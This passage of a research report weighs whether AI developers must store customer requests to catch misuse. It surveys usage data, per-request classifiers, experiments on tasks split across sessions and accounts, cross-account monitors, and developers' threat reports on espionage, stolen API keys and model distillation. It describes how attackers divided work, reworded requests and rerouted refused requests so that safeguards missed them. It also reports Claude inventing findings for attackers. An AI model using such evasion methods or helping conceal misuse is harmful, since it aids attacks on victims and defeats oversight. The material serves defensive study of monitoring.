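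Model-routing services, which pass customers' requests to models from many developers, can also measure traffic. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, one of these services. If the invoice firm had sent all its requests through a router, the router would have handled those to both developers. But a router has no record of customers who buy directly from a developer.

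| Source | What it counts | Share for software work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls on its public API | Nearly 50% | Other developers' models, whole sessions |
| *State of AI* | Tokens sent through OpenRouter | 58%, as Stein reports it | Traffic that goes directly to developers |
| Stein | Published agent tools | 67% | Private tools |
| Stein | Downloads of agent tools | 90% | Private tools, whether anyone used the download |

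In all these sources, software was the largest use of agents. Their percentages differ partly because they count different things, so the 50% and 90% figures don't contradict each other. Use also varies by product. In a 2025 study cited by Anthropic, Yang and colleagues found that productivity and learning tasks dominated at Perplexity, an AI search company.

Token and download counts don't show whether a person approved an action, so they can't confirm Anthropic's figures on risk or supervision. The other usage studies that Stein reviews draw on consumer products, including Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity's browser agent. None of the studies in that review covers traffic on OpenAI's or Google's own API, so it provides no estimates from Anthropic's main rivals to compare with Anthropic's own estimates of how often people supervise API agents.

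*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the features of 30 widely used agent products, including their autonomy, the controls on them and their safety measures. This helps buyers compare products, but it doesn't measure how people use them. The index concentrates on the most widely deployed agents, so an agent like the invoice firm's, built by one company for its own clients, would probably not appear in it.

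## Theory and experiments on detecting misuse across many requests

Usage statistics describe typical agents, not the unusual ones run by people misusing a model. To catch misuse, developers rely first on classifiers that check each request while the model is answering it, and these work even under zero data retention (ZDR). Whether developers need to store anything more depends on how much misuse the classifiers miss, and how much of that a detector that also used earlier requests would find.

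### What a classifier can judge from one request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As the model writes, a probe that takes little compute checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model also assesses it. The system evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply written in code words can look harmless on its own.

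When Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

A classifier that reads the whole request can connect the steps within a session but can't connect separate sessions. An attacker trying to steal a company's records could use one session to list the machines on a network, another to check whether some passwords work, and a third to copy files to a different server. Each task could be routine administration. The attacker can also spread the tasks over several accounts.

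Repeated attempts are another weakness. If a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which repeating unchanged requests eventually produced a reply without refusal wording for every goal. A model that graded the replies counted real success on only half of the goals, but that is still too many for a developer to assume that a request refused once will keep being refused.

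### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the odds that a customer is misusing the model are 1 to 100,000, and that misusers are twice as likely as innocent customers to send a request that the classifier flags. Each flagged request then doubles the odds. After n flagged requests, the odds are 2ⁿ to 100,000, and the probability of misuse is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 100,000).

| Suspicious requests | Probability of misuse | Innocent customers flagged for every ten misusers |
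|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 500,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 977 |
| 15 | 25% | 31 |
| 20 | 91% | 1 |

A developer that forgets each request after answering it is limited to the first row, because it only ever sees one suspicious request at a time. Acting on a single request would flag hundreds of thousands of innocent customers, so the developer has to ignore it. A developer that counts each customer's suspicious requests can wait until there are twenty before acting.

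The calculation assumes that, once we know whether a customer is a misuser, one suspicious request makes another neither more nor less likely. This assumption often fails. In the invoice job, a classifier might react to an odd file name that first appears in the third request. Because later requests repeat the conversation, the name could trigger the classifier in all 31 requests from the third to the 33rd. If each were counted separately, that one file name would multiply the odds of misuse by more than two billion.

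Legitimate work can also look suspicious for months. Suppose that 1,000 of a million customers test computer security for a living and are as likely as the ten misusers to reach twenty suspicious requests. The developer would then flag about 1,000 innocent customers along with the ten misusers, and a flagged customer would have about a 1% chance of being a misuser, rather than 91%.

Unsuspicious requests are also evidence. If the classifier finds 20% of a misuser's requests suspicious and 10% of everyone else's, each unsuspicious request multiplies the odds that the customer is a misuser by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A customer with 20 suspicious requests among 120 then has only a 0.008% probability of being a misuser, so an attacker who also does plenty of harmless work is much harder to find.

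Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. If ten exchanges in a million were misuse and Anthropic's classifier flagged 500, at least 490 of those would be innocent. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an agent's unethical actions from a partial record, assumes a far higher rate of 8%. Even at that rate, none of the models it tested had both few missed cases and few false alarms.

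### Experiments on divided tasks

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed early on that an attacker can divide a task between models. Its 300 tasks each called for a program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, refused them. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, usually lacked the skill. When the researchers gave Claude the harmless part of each task and Llama the rest, GPT-4 judged 43% of the results successful, compared with at most about 3% for either model alone.

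These models are long out of date, but developers still face the same difficulty. Claude received an ordinary programming question and gave a safe answer. Anthropic would not have found misuse in that exchange however long it kept the record, because the harmful step took place on a model the attacker could run privately.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions. From 4,800 candidates, the researchers kept those that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong, which left 50 in biology. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. When a weak model divided each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 51%. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses probably account for some of the correct answers.

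*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that dividing tasks into several requests made models respond more often but rarely produced highly actionable information. The tests involved text conversations and little effort by the attacker, so they may understate what someone could do with agents.

### What detectors gain from memory

The simplest record of earlier requests is the conversation itself. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, a language model that rereads a conversation at each new message and judges whether the tasks so far add up to something harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi re-tested the monitor on 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations, with each harmful task divided into three to thirteen parts.

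They also compared two monitors that judge the agent's latest action, one given only the current message and the other given everything before it as well. When the researchers let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, the one without history caught 78% of the harmful ones and the one with history caught 94%. Chen's version caught 96%, but did little better than chance at detecting prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a tool's output hijack an agent.

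At its best setting, the action monitor with history raised its first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the task was complete in only 43% of harmful conversations. Most of its other alarms came too early to be useful, before the agent had done anything harmful. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

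Since a basic API request already contains the history, a developer could gain the extra 16 percentage points without keeping anything after the reply.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is more relevant to tasks divided across separate sessions. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, scored only 0.60 on single prompts from divided tasks. The researchers also built a detector with a memory, which kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts from histories of 10 to 400 prompts and had a language model judge them together. Memory raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the judge was a specially trained but much smaller Llama Guard. This suggests that memory helps most when the judge can reason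 about how the prompts relate to each other. But false alarms rose sharply for every detector when attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

Keeping more text can make detection worse. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested three ways of using the same Claude model to detect 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Another model had rewritten the attacks to make each session look innocent.

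| What Claude read | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on 14 harmless but suspicious-looking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 | 9 |
| The full log of all sessions | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 most telling fragments | 19 | 3 |

The full logs took up at most 15% of what the model could read at once, so it missed half of the attacks despite having all the evidence. Azarafrooz attributes this partly to harmless material making the attacks harder to spot. The prompts also differed between the versions, the sample is small, and the author works for a security vendor, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. But Pramod and colleagues cite a similar 2026 result from Hills and colleagues. Monitors that were merely shown more history failed to catch an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes, while a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

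### Linking accounts

Memory attached to one user doesn't help when an attacker opens new accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts as they arrive:

1. A standard classifier gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software turns the request and its conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it with similar earlier requests.
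3. If the request is fairly suspicious, or similar requests from other sessions have been, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. That model allows or refuses the new request.

To create the attacks, the researchers used a freely available model to divide hacking exercises among GPT-5.2 agents and hide the overall purpose from them. In a first test, a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks when all parts of an attack were in one conversation, but only about 20% when they were in separate conversations. The researchers then hid the attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any request that was part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, at the same rate of false alarms.

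That gain is useful but modest, and it shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. Misuse is about 1,000 times rarer in the odds example above than in this simulation. At the false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a developer would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

The same monitor also caught repeated attempts. Six testers attacked successive versions for two months under 1,159 user IDs, often reusing variants of an attack after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Testers could still delay detection by changing their wording enough to separate related requests. The researchers partly corrected this weakness in the final version.

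### Scores and fingerprints instead of text

Some detectors remember numbers only. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a running total that works much like the odds calculation. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so after each turn of a conversation the system updates its total as follows:

new total = max(0, old total + log-odds of harm in this turn − usual log-odds in harmless conversations)

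The method raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long innocent opening cannot offset suspicious messages that come later. In the main test, adding the running total cut false alarms from 13.8% to 7.9% of harmless conversations, but lowered the share of attacks caught from 93.8% to 88.7%. The conversations averaged only about five turns, and the researchers did not carry totals over from one session to another.

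*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores a conversation by its riskiest turn, how persistently risk appears and how many categories of risk it contains. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. The attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts and the harmless conversations from real chats, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

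A developer could apply the same arithmetic to a whole account by storing a few numbers. This works well for repeated attempts, because most of the failures set off the classifier. It works badly when a task is divided so that each part looks harmless. A part that is no more suspicious than an ordinary request multiplies the odds by one, so they stay at 1 to 100,000 however many parts the developer counts.

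*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes fingerprints that keep some of a prompt's meaning, so that Microsoft's separate AI services could warn each other of attacks without sharing prompts. When one service flags a prompt, software removes personal details and computes an embedding. It then replaces each number in the embedding with a 1 or a 0, according to its sign, and flips some of these at random. Other services can search their own records for fingerprints similar to the resulting one. In a large-scale test, the method matched related attacks with 79.2% accuracy, about 93% of the accuracy of ordinary embeddings.

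The random changes are there because ordinary embeddings aren't safely anonymous. Researchers have reconstructed text from them. The method starts with a prompt that a service has already flagged, so it is better at finding copies of a known attack than at recognising the innocent-looking parts of a new one.

There is even less evidence on metadata. Gill and colleagues intended to share details such as the region and the tools used, which might help connect attacks, but they couldn't test this because no public dataset exists. Developers have the records needed to test it.

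### What the experiments imply for storage

The experiments support one part of Anthropic's case for its 30-day rule, that detectors need to keep some information across requests. But the detectors need very different records.

| Detector | What must remain after the reply | Readable text? | Links accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Nothing, if each request repeats the conversation | No | No |
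| Yan and colleagues | A running total and compact data on earlier turns | No | No |
| Gill and colleagues | Fingerprints, and metadata if available | No | Possibly, by matching similar attacks |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 30 prompts per user | Yes | No |
| Azarafrooz | 50 fragments from many sessions | Yes | Possibly, if the developer pools the sessions |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Scores, embeddings and suspicious excerpts | Yes, for the excerpts | Yes |

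The detectors that did best on tasks split across sessions all used a language model to read stored text, which supports keeping some text that software can read. None of them needed staff to read it, and Azarafrooz's results suggest that a well-chosen selection can work better than the full record.

Choosing what to keep is risky, however, because the classifier that chooses may miss the important part. A full record lets a developer search again with a better classifier, or after a tip about an attacker. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that monitors that run after the reply can perform better than real-time ones because they have more time and computing power, although they can't intervene immediately. Being able to analyze the record later is probably the best technical argument for keeping everything for a while, but none of these experiments measures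 how many more attacks a developer would catch that way.

They also don't show that the developer must hold the text. Software could analyse one customer's history wherever it is stored, and OpenAI is testing a system, Private Safety Processing, that can do this on the customer's own infrastructure. But to find an attacker who uses accounts at several customers, someone has to compare information from all of them, even if it is only scores or fingerprints.

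The 30-day period has the least support, since none of the experiments compares storage periods. A month would be longer than necessary for detecting an attack that takes an afternoon, but too short for one spread over a whole season. Keeping requests in memory longer can also cause false alarms, as ambiguous requests often did in an early version of Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor when they stayed in memory too long. A developer could test the period by checking how many confirmed cases of misuse it would still have caught with records kept for one day, a week or a month.

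## Campaigns that developers' threat reports have detected

Most of those experiments used simulated attackers. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from threat-intelligence reports, in which developers describe misuse they investigated and stopped. The reports show who got past the developers' safeguards, for how long, and sometimes how the developers detected them. But they don't show what share of misuse developers catch, because they can't include campaigns that nobody noticed, and Anthropic picks the most notable and novel cases for its reports.

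Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that does this work, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's policies, intelligence partners and public information. For many cases, the company doesn't say which of these it used.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so catching an attacker there is weak evidence that it could catch an agent that a customer built on the API.

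### Attacks run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for weak systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and copied files. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000.

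The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code reads for context. The file claimed that the work was authorised security testing but also contained detailed attack methods. Since the file supplied context for every interaction, Anthropic presumably received this incriminating text many times.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed the operation. It banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It also developed a second detection method so that its standard enforcement system would catch similar behaviour, which suggests the system had not caught this case reliably.

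Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more elaborate campaign. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who misuse AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

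Its operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They told Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. The framework, which was the attackers' own software, held the plan that connected the sessions, tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions. The experiments simulated this kind of divided attack.

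Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had already been working. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

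### How autonomous was GTG-1002?

Anthropic estimated from the pattern of traffic that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. The traffic peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was processing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

Anthropic's two example timelines fit the estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Even with the longest human time and the shortest machine time, human work makes up about 14% of the total time in each example.

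But these figures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. He estimates that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten, and says a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the operators had to check its results.

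Outside experts raised other doubts. Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity researcher, objected that the techniques were all standard and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses or files that would let another organisation recognise the same attacker. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without these indicators, potential victims couldn't check whether the group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had really speeded up and how often people had to intervene.

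Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could run a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is weak evidence that Anthropic can catch a state group that is trying to hide.

None of these critics disputed that the group had used Claude. They mostly questioned how much Claude helped and whether outsiders could verify Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since shared more indicators, including for many of the cases in its September 2026 report.

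The investigation also shows that metadata can reveal users' work schedules. According to CyberScoop, the usage logs showed people working from nine to six, taking weekends off and apparently stopping for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic treated this schedule as minor support for its attribution, alongside the choice of targets and overlaps with the infrastructure of known groups.

### Spies and weapons engineers in 2026

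Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

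The group's agents helped with nearly every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. They also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files without human involvement. People stepped in mainly to adjust "skills", which are reusable instructions for Claude Code, so at least part of the operation ran through Anthropic's own tool.

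Anthropic doesn't explain how or when it noticed GTG-20006, or how long the group had been using Claude. It says only that, as in its other cyber cases, it disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. In July 2026, Microsoft published a separate report on how the operation delivered malware and stole data. A model developer may see someone preparing an attack, which complements what a company investigating infected devices can see when the attack arrives.

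In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several instances of Claude at once, one to write code, one to review it and one to do research. It also split the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the company found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work.

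The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. API logs could not record the launch itself, so Anthropic learned of it from this request. A developer can learn about events outside its logs this way only if the user chooses to describe them.

An Iranian operation that built malware and fake login pages provides more direct evidence that splitting up a task helps attackers get around safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator later spread the work over smaller sessions. The operation used free accounts on Claude's website, so it also provides little evidence about agents on the API.

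### Agents that run on stolen keys

Anyone who copies a customer's API key can send requests at that customer's expense. Anthropic describes several attackers who did this. Their cases are more relevant to customers' agents because the traffic came through customers' API accounts.

Several of the attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. When they broke into companies, they took the AI keys they found. They used one of the stolen keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity company and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. In a separate theft from a software supplier, agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

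Anthropic says it detected and banned accounts associated with the group and worked with the authorities and victims. It doesn't explain what first alerted it or what ended the three weeks. The key's owner may have noticed an unexpected bill, or Anthropic may have noticed unfamiliar activity on the account.

A stolen key also hides the thief, because the developer's records point to the legitimate owner. The owner may have been a customer for years, with a real company and a valid payment card, so checks on new accounts wouldn't help. If the owner had zero data retention (ZDR), it would cover the thief's requests too. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys had ZDR.

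In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist searched published software for exposed keys and rotated requests among them, so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked.

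The hacktivist's own software managed a team of agents, so this case is one of the closest to a customer-built agent. To see the whole campaign, Anthropic would have had to connect accounts that belonged to unrelated owners. It doesn't explain how it did so, but the hacktivist's network addresses, which it published, may have helped.

These durations help in judging Anthropic's 30-day storage period, which none of the experiments tested. If Anthropic had noticed the ShinyHunters affiliates' use of the key only on the last day, 30 days of stored text would have covered all three weeks, while seven days would have covered only a third. For the hacktivist's campaign, 30 days would barely have been enough. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic can keep flagged text for much longer.

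A third attacker, GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several developers' models. The attacker immediately began using the keys, and later targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

### Programs built on the API

Some operators write their own software and open accounts for it, as an ordinary customer would. One person in rural Bangladesh, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006, wrote a program that called Claude's API to produce fake political news for social media. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in about 100 batches, each containing 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions.

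The operator rotated through 29 accounts, an average of only three or four batches per account. Each account's activity would have looked small, but the fixed format would have made the accounts easy to link to each other. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations, banned the accounts and built a detector for the same pattern of behaviour. It doesn't say how long the operation had been running.

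A Chinese app studio ran a far larger campaign, with more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio bought access to Claude through resellers, and it used other developers' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to create images.

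The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible in any single exchange, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Individual requests would therefore have given even a better classifier little evidence of abuse. Anthropic doesn't say what first led it to the studio, but it notes that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts from these reseller networks.

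OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar mix of people and automation in a scam that probably operated from Cambodia. A group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer together ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. An automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers later pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

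Much of the evidence seems to have come from ChatGPT rather than the API. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and staff, to ask how to connect their software to OpenAI's API, and to write daily reports on how much money they might still take from each victim. Without those conversations, the API customer might have looked like an ordinary company running a flirtatious chatbot. OpenAI doesn't say how it detected the scam or how long the scam had been running, and it couldn't verify the scammers' figures.

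### A research platform that used zero data retention

One of Anthropic's 2026 cases bears directly on ZDR. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute.

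Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content. But the platform's developers also used Claude to build it, through resellers and fake accounts that did not have ZDR. This seems to have let Anthropic see details of the operation that it couldn't get from the scientists' own requests.

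Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR). The operator also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. Klein said the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic uses this and similar cases to argue that it needs to verify users and retain data to offer help with advanced biology safely. The case shows that a customer can use ZDR to hide risky work, although the first alarm came from a classifier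 that works without stored text.

In a related case, a single account sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days, but it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A detector that stores each account's most suspicious requests would have mixed these customers' requests together. One customer used Claude to write a complete grant application about poxviruses in roughly an hour. Anthropic connected the reseller's logins to proxies (servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned network of accounts had also used.

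### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make a small model more capable cheaply. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission. These campaigns show how well a developer can connect accounts, although the people behind them usually aren't using agents to attack anyone.

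Anthropic attributes the campaigns below to five Chinese companies with high confidence.

| Company | Period measured in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
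| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before its answer, and saved the results to train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. A dozen average coding sessions in the *TraceLab* data would generate roughly as many exchanges as one of these accounts did in a day, so a single account could have looked like a busy software team's.

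Moonshot's accounts were even less conspicuous. According to Anthropic, the company secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. A limit on each account's use would catch neither campaign unless it was strict enough to block many ordinary customers too.

Anthropic looks for irregular activity and uses metadata to find accounts that belong to the same proxy network. It tries to identify the organisation behind the network so that it can act against all the network's accounts together. It also has classifiers that detect attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

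With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers had been editing this material to make the model reveal its reasoning. Because of the change, anyone monitoring an agent can also put more trust in the history in those accounts' requests.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes a similar campaign against the company. The earliest activity OpenAI observed took place in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says only that it discovered the campaign recently, so the campaign may have run for up to 13 weeks.

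Both developers have a commercial interest in accusing people of copying their models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions without its data, and The Next Web reports that Beijing rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory. But Anthropic can directly measure the number of accounts and the volume of traffic, so those figures are more reliable than its judgement about who was responsible.

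### What happened after the bans

Someone whose account is banned may have others. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because the three companies used the same proxy services. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi news operator to try again too, so it banned the accounts and also built a detector for the program's behaviour.

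Bans also don't stop finished software that runs without the developer's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on the service's own computers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further development but not the surveillance. The missile engineers in Yemen had also already built simulation software that didn't need Claude.

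Finding these operators' activity a few weeks earlier would have mattered more than a stricter response afterwards, but Anthropic gives the dates needed to measure a delay in very few of its cases. One case that allows a rough estimate is a fake news network run by a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, its websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic treats as a sign of coordination. The report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onwards, so the account apparently remained active for at least another 11 weeks.

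### Which signals recur

The 2026 cyber cases are the most relevant to agents, but Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to any of them. The other cases show more clearly which signals matter. The last column of the table is an inference from how each signal works, because Anthropic doesn't publish the records it used.

| Signal | Example | What the developer would need to keep |
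|---|---|---|
| Unusually sustained activity | GTG-1002 | The number and times of requests |
| One request that a classifier flags | The chikungunya grant application | The flagged request |
| Shared proxies or similar sign-ups | The reseller's account, the distillation networks | Account and network records |
| The same wording or format in many accounts | The Bangladeshi news program, Alibaba's added instruction | Text, or fingerprints of it |
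| A tip, or suspicious posts in public | Influence campaigns in Africa | Account records, and text to confirm the tip |

Links between accounts matter in nearly all the large API cases, and a developer can often find them without reading any prompts. An operator who spreads work over many accounts hides its volume but leaves more metadata, because they have to register, pay for and connect to each account. An operator who uses stolen keys avoids leaving much of this metadata, because the keys' owners have already registered and paid.

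Stored text seems to matter more once an investigation has begun. For GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that searched for unknown flaws in security products, Anthropic could describe sequences of thousands of tool calls. In some influence campaigns, it found that operators had reused the same instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Anthropic could hardly have learned about the sequences or the reused instructions from metadata alone.

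Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the clearest example in its reports of a search through past activity that may not have been flagged at the time, which a full record makes possible. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of that activity it held as text, or how many of the efforts its classifiers had already flagged.

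The same uncertainty affects the other cases. If most of the evidence came from flagged text, the developers could have done these investigations without storing everyone else's text. The reports therefore support keeping some text, but they don't show that a developer has to keep all of it.

Attackers also divide their work between AI companies, so one developer can't see all of it, however much data it stores. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several AI models, and both the dating studio and the biology platform did so in 2026.

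Tips can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, and a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Public posts can also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader influence operation built around a website. Influence campaigns are easier to find this way because they have to publish something. An agent that breaks into a company's network leaves no public trace, so the first outsider who could notice is usually the victim.

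## Misuse that outsiders found, and what the reports leave out

A detection rate is the number of cases a developer caught divided by the number that took place. Threat reports give only the first number. Anthropic's reports could look the same whether it caught 832 attackers and missed 168, a detection rate of 83%, or caught 832 and missed 83,000, a rate of 1%.

Totals for banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about ten times the 1.1 million it reported for the second half of 2024. More users, more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement could explain the increase. The 2026 total also covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

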